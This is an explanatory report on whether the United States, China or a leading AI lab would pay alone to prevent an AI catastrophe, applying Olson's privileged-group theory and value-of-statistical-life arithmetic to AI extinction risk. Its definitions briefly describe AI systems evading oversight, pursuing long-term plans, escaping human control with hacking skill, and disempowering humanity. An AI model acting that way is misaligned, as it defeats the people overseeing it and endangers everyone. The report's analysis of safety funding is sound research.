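# Would the United States, China or a Leading AI Lab Pay Alone to Prevent an AI Catastrophe? Olson's Privileged Group Applied to Extinction Risk

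## Background: who might pay for protection against an AI catastrophe

Suppose a government concludes that advanced AI has a real chance of killing everyone, including its own citizens. It would have reason to fund research on controlling such systems, or to slow its own AI program, even if no other country cared, so it might not need anyone else's agreement before acting.

The same question arises for a company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI will do civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI in the world, and its owners and staff would suffer that damage along with everyone else.

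Economists usually expect people to leave others to pay for protection against a shared danger, because such protection is a public good. They are often right, but whether this holds for AI depends on how much the largest players stand to lose and how much they can achieve alone.

### Public goods and free-riding

Suppose ten households share an unlit private lane. A street lamp costs $1,000, and each household would give up to $300 to have the light. The lamp is worth $3,000 to them together, but no household will buy it alone, because it would be spending $1,000 on $300 worth of light. Asking for voluntary contributions may not help either. Once the lamp is up, it benefits every household equally, including those that gave nothing, so each has a reason to claim it can't afford to contribute and hope the others will. Taking the benefit while others pay is called free-riding.

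The lamp is a public good because it is non-excludable (nobody can keep a non-payer from using it) and non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves just as much for the next). Most goods lack at least one of these properties. A satellite network is excludable because it can shut out people who do not subscribe. Fish in the open ocean are non-excludable because nobody can fence them off, but they are rivalrous because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others.

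If one household on the lane instead values the light at $1,500, it will buy the lamp itself, and the other nine will benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and the argument about AI depends on whether the world has a member like that.

### What the protection is against

In this report, an AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. The definition deliberately excludes smaller harms, such as a biased hiring program or even an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network that kills many people. Those harms would leave most of the world intact, so a distant government might reasonably treat them as somebody else's problem, but it could not treat extinction that way.

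Loss of control is the route to catastrophe that gets most attention. The International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific assessment, uses the phrase for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains that such scenarios could arise if systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Computer Weekly reported that the 2026 edition judged that existing systems could not yet bring this about, and that the evidence was too thin to determine when or how they might. The leading models have become considerably more capable since that judgment in February.

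Some prominent scientists think the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within three decades. Others put the chance far lower, but even a small chance of extinction might justify spending a lot on prevention.

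### How well the label fits

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treatment of the subject. It was written by sixteen researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, and it compares AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. In each of these fields, a country that invests in protection also protects countries that invest nothing.

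Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety works much the same way. A safety measure tends to protect people well beyond the company or country that paid for it. The developer bears the cost but captures only part of the benefit, so markets will probably supply too little safety. In September 2024, a group of leading Chinese and Western AI scientists meeting in Venice called on the world to recognize AI safety as a global public good.

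Preventing an AI catastrophe most closely fits the definition of a public good in the extreme case. If no AI system ever escapes human control, Paraguay and the United States are equally safe from that event, and Paraguay's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. Many smaller AI harms are more local, and a country can deal with much of its own exposure through its own laws.

Even so, the label has some rough edges, and they matter for anyone asking who would pay.

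AI safety is produced with private goods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research money and skilled people are all rivalrous and excludable. A chip running safety tests can't train the next product at the same time, and a researcher employed by one company isn't working for its competitor. The resulting safety may be free to the world, but whoever produces it gives up other valuable uses of those resources.

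Some safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes AI more powerful. The paper treats monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms as fairly separable. Research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on reliability is much more entangled, because the same advance can yield a better product. A lab may willingly fund this research because it captures part of the return, but it may keep the results secret for the same reason. It may also relabel ordinary product development as safety, which the paper discusses as "safety-washing".

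A few companies and states build the most powerful AI systems, and there is a straightforward moral case that they should make those systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues also raise the political worry that treating safety as a good that belongs to everyone may leave nobody in particular responsible for providing it.

The label still seems usable. The paper separates the core good, which is safety from dangerous AI, from the tools that produce it, and the core good can be public even where the tools are not. But "paying for AI safety" covers quite different actions. One is spending on research and safeguards. Another is restraint, which means slowing, pausing or limiting one's own AI development to lower the risk. Restraint can cost very little money, but the advantage the actor gives up may be worth far more than any research budget.

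### The candidate payers

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states might act as a privileged group for some global goods, because a great power pursuing its own interests can protect others as a by-product. They add that great powers acting without coordination could also feed a race. The obvious candidates to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe are the United States, China and the leading frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

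Frontier AI development is concentrated in fewer companies in the United States than in China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of firms with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan. Gul sees this as a national strength, since China could stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed badly. It also makes any single Chinese lab a weak candidate for restraint, because the others would carry on if it stopped. In China, the state is therefore the plausible candidate to pay for protection.

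Computing power (compute) is the easiest part of each actor's position to measure. The research group Epoch AI tracks it in several ways, which give different results. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by where they end up, and puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner, and gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held more than 70%, with Google holding about a quarter of the world total. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it probably understates what China can use. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute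 through 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI was using around 10 to 15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together 15 to 20%. These estimates are tentative, and the shares could change fast. If the top two labs start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they would use about 80% within five years.

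OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of the compute they use, so if either lab stopped training and gave up its chips, the owner could rent them to a competitor. Rivals already make such deals for commercial reasons. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of its main data centers, to Anthropic.

The United States has the strongest AI models, though the size of its lead depends on the test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as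 models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

Other evidence makes the race look closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, as summarized in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a public leaderboard based on user preferences, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found the same model well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The hacking result should probably count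 for more here than the leaderboard, because skill at breaking into computers would help an AI system get out of human control.

A lead of seven or eight months is large enough that American restraint would change what the most powerful AI can do, at least for a while, but short enough that the effect could wear off. Today's gap may be a poor guide to how long that would take. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, written amid this year's calls for American labs to slow down together, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and training on the outputs of American models. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs will have less to copy, though how much less is uncertain.

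The list of candidates may also grow. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. So many actors who could never pay to protect the world may soon be able to endanger it.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about AI safety funding often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone pays at all, whether they pay enough, and whether the spending works.

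A household on the lane might pay for a lamp, but one too dim to reach the far end. Or it might buy an excellent lamp and find that people still trip because of a broken step. Similarly, an AI lab could spend heavily on safety research, but still much less than the world's interest would justify, and a competitor could build the dangerous system anyway.

Free-riding is mainly an argument about whether actors pay enough. Blomquist and colleagues argue that when many actors rely on each other's efforts, total investment falls below the level that would be best for everyone. One actor may still pay a great deal, so global underinvestment in AI safety doesn't mean that nobody will act without a treaty. A large safety budget can also fall short of what is needed to make the world safe.

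Whether the United States, China or a lab would pay alone depends partly on whether paying would work, because a sensible actor considers what it would get for the money. The important quantity is the actor's stake, which is the value it places on a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If the US government expects a Chinese company to build the same dangerous system eight months later, it will value an American pause as eight months of safety, perhaps with some chance of finding a solution in that time.

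So the answer to the opening question may depend on the kind of protection. Blomquist and colleagues say that negotiating an international agreement can waste time and resources if a single organization could carry out the measure effectively alone, and that concentrating on individual firms is wasteful when a measure needs international coordination.

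## Olson's test and the argument built on it

A sensible government or lab will pay alone for a protective measure if its own benefit exceeds the cost. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) made this into a test for any group whose members want the same public good.

Call the total benefit to the group V, one member's share of that benefit F, and the cost of the good C. The member's own gain is then F × V, and it has reason to pay the whole bill if

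F × V > C.

On the private lane, one household valued a $1,000 lamp at $1,500 and nine others valued it at $300 each. The total value, V, is therefore $4,200, and the first household's share is about 36%. The lamp costs about 24% of V, which is less than that share, so the household gains by buying it alone. Olson claimed only a "presumption" that such a member will pay, because the test assumes that members decide independently, without bargaining.

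### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

A group is privileged if at least one member passes the test. Such a group can get the good without any organization or agreement, though an agreement might spread the cost or increase the amount provided.

If all ten households value the lamp at $300, none passes the test, because each gets 10% of the total benefit and the lamp costs a third of it. Four of them could still pay $250 each and come out $50 ahead. If one of the four dropped out, the other three would owe $333 each for $300 worth of light and would probably cancel the order. Knowing this, each of the four may keep paying, or it may hold out in the hope that one of the other six steps in. Olson called such a group intermediate and thought that theory could not predict what it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that even in a large group,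 a much smaller subgroup would often gain by paying on its own, but would then have its own free-riding problem.

A town of 10,000 households might need $1 million worth of street lighting, which each household again values at $300. The lighting would be worth three times its cost, as the lamp was. But a household that gave $100 would cover only 0.01% of the cost, and nobody would notice if it kept the money. Olson called this a latent group. He thought it would get no lighting unless someone forced the members to pay, as a town does through taxes, or gave contributors a separate reward.

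Whether a group is privileged depends on more than its size. *Paradox of Group Size* points out that Olson's conclusion about large groups rests on the empirical hypothesis that the goods they want cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. This seems reasonable for most goods but could be false for some. If one resident owned most of the shops in town and valued the lighting at $1.5 million, the town would be privileged despite its 9,999 other households. Olson expected a group to be more likely to act when its members' interests were very unequal and the good was extremely valuable compared with its cost.

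### Why a lone payer buys too little

A member who passes the test will buy some of the good, but probably not enough. Suppose a second lamp would be worth $800 to the keen household and $160 to each of the others. The lane as a whole would get $2,240 worth of light for another $1,000. But the keen household won't buy the lamp, because it would get only $800 worth of light for its $1,000, and each of the other households would get even less.

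In general, a lone payer stops when its own gain from a little more of the good equals the extra cost. The group would do best if spending continued until the whole group's gain from a little more equaled that cost. Because the payer receives only the fraction F of each gain, it turns down any extra spending that returns the group less than 1/F times what it costs. The keen household turns down anything that returns the group less than $2.80 per dollar. The shortfall grows as the largest member's share gets smaller.

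The other nine households pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the same reasoning to countries. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To put numbers on their example, suppose Big Atlantis would buy ten divisions if it were alone and Little Atlantis would buy four. Once they are allies, each division protects both countries. If Big Atlantis buys ten, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. In this simple version, the larger country pays the whole cost. When Olson and Zeckhauser took into account that a country becomes more reluctant to spend as its sacrifices grow, the split became less extreme, but the larger country still paid more than its share.

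Their figures for NATO in 1964 roughly fit the theory. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defense, while Denmark spent 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was an exception at 7.7%, which Zeckhauser later attributed to its remaining colonies. He also recalled their main conclusion, that the United States was getting about as much help from its allies as it should have expected.

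The larger country can't easily get its allies to spend more by threatening to cut its own defense. It would suffer most from carrying out the threat, so they would have little reason to believe it. The same would presumably apply to a great power that threatened to stop protecting the world from AI.

Olson and Zeckhauser described one exception to free riding among allies. In an all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity, a country may want so much protection that it keeps up its own spending however much protection its allies provide. Britain maintained its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as the United States mobilized. A government that feared extinction enough might do the same, but few seem to fear AI that much.

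### What is different about extinction

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if every life counts equally, it receives about 4% of the benefit from preventing extinction. A household in the large town also receives a small share of the benefit, and it pays nothing. But the country's share can still be very large in absolute terms, because the total benefit is enormous and the country would lose everything it has in a catastrophe.

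Suppose a safety program costs $100 billion and reduces the risk by an amount worth $5 trillion to the world. A country that receives 4 percent of the benefit gains $200 billion, twice the cost, so it should pay even if every other country refuses. If the program dealt with a milder danger and was worth only $1 trillion to the world, the same 4 percent would be $40 billion, and the country would decline. Its decision changes only because the total benefit is smaller.

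The number of other beneficiaries doesn't matter for this decision, because F × V is the payer's own gain, written as a share of everyone's. Olson acknowledged that he could have made the same point from the individual's costs and benefits alone, and said he included the group because he was studying the effect of its size. If the population outside the United States doubled, F would fall and V would rise, but an American program to prevent extinction would be worth the same to Americans.

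Olson considered a case like this in a footnote. He imagined a good so cheap that one member of a small group would gain by buying it alone, then supposed that millions of people joined the group without raising the cost. The original member would still buy the good, so the large group would have some of it, though far too little. Olson dismissed the case as "surely empirically trivial". The argument about AI works only if he was wrong, at least about protection against extinction.

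The philosopher Toby Ord, among others, argues that a nation acting alone to reduce extinction risk bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. This is correct, and it implies a severe shortfall in protection. By the 1/F rule, a country with a 4% share will turn down any measure that returns less than $25 to the world for each dollar spent, which probably rules out a lot of worthwhile safety work. But it will still pay for measures that return more than $25, so we should expect some protection, though too little.

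### The six premises

The arithmetic alone can't establish that the United States or anyone else will pay. Congleton (2015) argues in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* that the number of privileged groups in a society depends on politics, technology and culture as well as economics and group size. The good is also a lower chance of an AI catastrophe, so its value to an actor depends on how likely the actor thinks the catastrophe is and how much its own effort would help.

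The argument that a leading actor will pay alone therefore needs six premises:

1. The actor values its survival far more than the protection costs.
2. It thinks the risk is large enough to be worth acting on.
3. Its politics lets it count that risk, even if the harm seems distant and improbable.
4. Its effort lowers the risk even if nobody else helps.
5. The race prize (the advantage it expects from reaching advanced AI before its rivals) does not outweigh the gain in safety.
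6. It does not wait for another actor to pay.

The first five fit into an expanded version of Olson's test. Let L be what the actor would lose in a catastrophe, by its own valuation, and p the probability it puts on one. Let e be the fraction of that risk its own effort would remove, and w the weight its politics gives to the danger, from zero to one. C is again the direct cost, and R is the part of the race prize that the actor expects to give up. It pays alone if

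w × p × e × L > C + R.

Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a program would remove a twentieth of it. The program cuts the risk by half a percentage point, so it is worth 0.5% of L. If politicians give the danger only half the weight it deserves, the program's value falls to 0.25% of L. If they also put the risk at 0.1% instead of 10%, it falls by another factor of 100. Because the terms on the left multiply, a very large L can make up for a modest estimate of the risk, but if the program has no effect, the product is zero whatever the other terms are.

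*Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, which models how much a society should spend, illustrates both points. Across many simulations, optimal spending averages more than 8% of GDP, even without counting any concern for future generations. In most of the cases where spending isn't worthwhile, the risk is low and the way of reducing it is ineffective.

On the right-hand side, C is usually the main cost of safety research, and R the main cost of restraint.

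The formula doesn't account for waiting for someone else to pay. An actor might pass the test easily and still hold back because it expects a rival to pay and would rather have the protection for free.

### Who thinks self-interest is enough

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, made the optimistic case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He expected AI developers to take care because extinction would kill their own people too. He rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a nuclear threat works by hurting the other side, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt whoever caused it. Even if the United States and China believed that the first to reach human-level AI would "win the universe", he thought both would take significantly less risk, because extinction would still be worse than losing.

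Shah's extremely rough guess was a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. He relied partly on developers being careful, but most on AI improving gradually, so that smaller failures would come first and researchers would fix the underlying problems. He put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. So developers' fear of extinction may not help much unless they see the danger in time. Shah was also talking mainly about developers avoiding dangerous steps of their own, which is a weaker claim than saying they would pay to protect the world from somebody else's AI.

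Katja Grace made a related argument in TIME in 2023. In an ordinary arms race one side can win, but in a race to build advanced AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared this race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where someone who sprints may drown along with everyone else. An individual might then do best to go slowly, even without an agreement. Grace thought this might not hold for researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune, who may care a great deal about which company gets there first.

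*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most formal version of the argument. It models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause for safety. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The value of winning safely is set at 1, and the harm from losing control can be greater than 1. If a state believes this harm is large enough, its best choice is to pause, in some cases even if its rival keeps racing.

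One of the four scenarios comes close to a privileged group. The leading state pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the weaker one races to catch up. But the leader pauses partly because it would probably win even after a delay. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, so the result is more encouraging for a country with a long lead than for one that is seven or eight months ahead.

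Roussel and colleagues say their conclusion contradicts the prevailing view that each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, warned that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Someone can hold this view and still agree that extinction would be terrible, if they think the prize for winning the race is large or the risk is small.

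Ord is pessimistic for a different reason. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he said that humanity could manage these risks without much difficulty if it were a single player. He worried that if one country held off on a technology, others might run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. This doubt about whether acting alone would work damages the case for a lone payer more than the small-share claim does. A country may still pay for a large benefit when it gets only 4% of it, but it has no reason to pay for a pause that doesn't reduce the danger.

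AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* goes further and argues that fear of extinction would not reliably stop even the people best placed to prevent it. It describes someone who cares a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their own career. Cancelling their project would spare humanity a 1% chance of extinction but badly damage that career. To this person, avoiding that 1% chance is worth less than a tenth of their career, so they may well go ahead. If they also believe someone else will build the same system anyway, stopping seems to achieve even less.

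This person could agree with Shah that extinction is worse than losing. Shah was comparing the two outcomes, while the person is comparing a small chance of extinction with a near certainty of losing. A state has far more at stake than one career, so the same 1% should matter more to it, provided that its decision-makers count the whole country's loss and not just their own.

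## What one country's survival is worth in a cost-benefit test

The case for a lone payer assumes that the payer values its own survival far more than the protection costs. Governments can check this with the method they already use to decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost, which puts a money value on lowering people's risk of death. They could apply the same value to a lower risk of extinction.

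### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so economists say the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) explains that the figure describes how much of their own income people would exchange for a lower risk to themselves. It does not mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $10 million.

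Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from people's behavior. American agencies rely mainly on wages. If a dangerous job pays more than a similar safe one, the difference is roughly what workers want in return for the extra risk. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department updates it for inflation and income growth. The calculations below use a rounder and more cautious $10 million.

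### What the United States would gain

An AI safety program that cost $100 billion and lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, since the United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, the gain would be $3.4 trillion, or 34 times the cost. The program would break even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. This calculation excludes the benefits to foreigners and future generations.

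Shulman and Thornley work through a more cautious version with actual policies in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that a government can justify spending far more on catastrophe prevention without appealing to longtermism, the view that the fate of future generations matters enormously. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people.

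They mostly use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

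Shulman and Thornley's proposed measures include vaccine prototypes, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To keep their estimate of the benefits low, they value each life at $7 million, discount future benefits at 7% a year, and assume that the government pays everything at the start but the benefits come only at the end of the decade. The benefit to Americans is still $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to people already alive. If the measures lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, and each life is worth $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

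This is good evidence that the United States underspends on catastrophes in general, but weaker evidence about AI. The itemized budget comes to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that those measures would be worthwhile even if they prevented only outbreaks as bad as Covid. The AI portion could fail completely without changing the overall result much. But at $10 million per American life, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 340,000.

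Shulman and Thornley also describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that splits the cost. At $10 million per life and with no discounting, the benefit to the United States would be $3.4 trillion, so it should pay the whole trillion itself. Whether a country should pay alone or only as part of a coalition can therefore depend on how its analysts value lives and how much they discount future benefits.

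### How much to spend

The average of 8% of GDP in the previous section comes from the economist Charles Jones's model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

Jones first compares the risk from AI with Covid. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in economic activity to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones uses this comparison only as a starting point and doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid. A more direct estimate uses the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but spread over 10 to 20 years it is between 5% and 10% of income a year.

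That would be the price of removing the whole risk, which money may not be able to do. In the model's baseline case:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and society has ten years to prepare.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- An entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- People care only about their own lives.

Jones calculates that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best amount falls to 5.9%. If the initial risk is 2%, it rises to 23.2%, and if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, it reaches 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile in 65% of them, and the best amount was zero in 33%.

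These percentages are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation they are supposed to refine. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American at today's GDP. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The gap seems to arise because the model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but compares the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with the sacrifice of a single year. If so, the 8% average is also too high, and the $100,000 calculation is a better guide.

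In the later version, a chapter in the University of Chicago Press book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that 1% would be more than $310 billion a year and that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The imagined $100 billion program would be a one-time cost of about a third of that annual sum.

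### The same test for China

People in poorer countries have less income to trade for safety, so the value of a statistical life is usually lower there. It is lower because a given number of dollars is a bigger sacrifice for them, not because their lives matter less.

*Estimation of Relative Risk of Mortality and Economic Burden*, a study of heat deaths in Wuhan, lists survey estimates of the value of a life in China that range from 667,000 yuan in Beijing to 4.02 million yuan in Sichuan. The Sichuan figure is about $570,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. In a country of about 1.4 billion people, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 1.4 million lives in expectation, worth roughly $800 billion at the Sichuan figure. That is about eight times the cost of the $100 billion program, so China would break even if the program cut the risk by 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in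 8,000.

With the lowest Beijing figure, the gain is only about $130 billion and the break-even cut is around 1 in 1,300, so China still passes, but barely. The true figure is probably higher because incomes have risen since the older surveys. American methods also give much higher values for China than local surveys do, according to *Air quality and health co-benefits of China's carbon dioxide emissions peaking*, which preferred the local values because they better fit Chinese conditions.

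By this measure the United States has a stake about four times as large as China's, though it has a quarter as many people. Under this test, the United States is therefore the more likely of the two to pay for an expensive safety program alone. A program that uses Chinese engineers might cost less than $100 billion, which would narrow the difference.

### Whether the price holds for extinction

At $10 million each, all American lives together are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than 100 times the country's annual GDP and more than the United States could ever pay. The value of a statistical life is based on small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk usually can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* makes the general point that societies have limited money and other uses for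 it, so a lower risk of death can't have infinite value.

This is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies the total value of American lives by a large risk. It matters much less for the $100 billion program, which would cost each American about $294 and lower their chance of death by 1 in 1,000, a benefit valued at $10,000. That reduction is ten times the usual size in these studies, so people might pay somewhat less for each unit of safety. But even if they would pay only a tenth as much, the gain would still be $340 billion. The program would break even with a reduction of 1 in 34,000, which is smaller than the risks economists normally price.

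The objection has more force against spending on the scale Jones discusses. Jones answers that a year's GDP is the wrong limit, because the payment protects perhaps 40 more years of life. In the model, people also become more reluctant to give up consumption as they get poorer. A rough formula that ignores this reluctance and the falling returns to safety spending gives 40% of GDP in the baseline case, instead of 15.8%.

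The standard price may also be too low for extinction, because it counts the end of a country as many separate deaths and puts no value on the survival of its culture or institutions. It also doesn't measure the harm of permanent disempowerment, in which people live on under AI systems they can't control.

### How much risk a dollar removes

Everyone who runs this test has to guess how effective the spending will be. Shulman and Thornley judge that, in a vast set of imagined worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but nobody can check the estimate by observation.

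The break-even figure makes the guess easier, because an official only has to decide whether the program would reduce the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 34,000. The program must remove about 0.03% of the risk if the risk is 10%, or about 0.3% of it if the risk is 1%. This seems achievable for a well-run research program on a neglected problem.

But the United States could also lose money on the program. Jones' baseline assumption about effectiveness implies that $100 billion would lower a 1% risk by only about 1 in 90,000, which would not justify the cost. The 0.1-point reduction in the example assumes that the money works about 90 times better. Neither assumption is based on data, and Jones chose the baseline for illustration. Some spending could even increase the risk by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner.

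Returns probably also fall as spending rises. The first few billion dollars can pay for the most promising research and the best people, but later money may fund weaker projects or bid up salaries. A country may therefore stop after one program, as the keen household stopped after one lamp.

### When restraint costs lives

The main cost considered so far has been money. Restraint would instead delay the benefits of advanced AI for a country's own citizens, since the technology might cure diseases and make people much richer. This loss is separate from the race prize, because citizens would face the same delay even if the country had no rivals.

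*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines how much extinction risk is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. In a 2023 draft of the paper, people whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their consumption would use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. People for whom extra wealth loses its value somewhat faster, a common assumption in economics, would stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the risk were 2% a year, neither group would use the AI.

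Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than wealth does. Jones also considers a single gamble, in which humanity either survives the arrival of AI and gets 10% growth or dies immediately. With the more cautious preferences, the gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%. More consumption adds little to a rich person's life, but extra years don't lose their value in the same way, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take away.

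Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to AI risk, pushes this reasoning further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

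(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33%.

Launching now and never launching are rarely the only options, and a delay can make the launch safer. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is zero for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and more than nine years for 50%. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment.

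The same reasoning can reverse the result for the United States. In Jones' example of halved mortality, the annual death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which would prevent 1.7 million deaths a year among 340 million Americans. Suppose the United States lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points by delaying AI for a year instead of funding research. It saves 340,000 lives in expectation but loses 1.7 million to diseases that AI would have prevented. At $10 million per life, a gain of $3.4 trillion becomes a net loss of $13.6 trillion, even if the pause costs no money. For the same reduction in risk, a pause would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about ten weeks.

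A year's pause therefore has to lower the risk by more than half a percentage point. A year of serious safety work might remove a twentieth of the risk, which would be enough if the risk is 10%, but it is much less likely to remove half, which is what a 1% risk would require.

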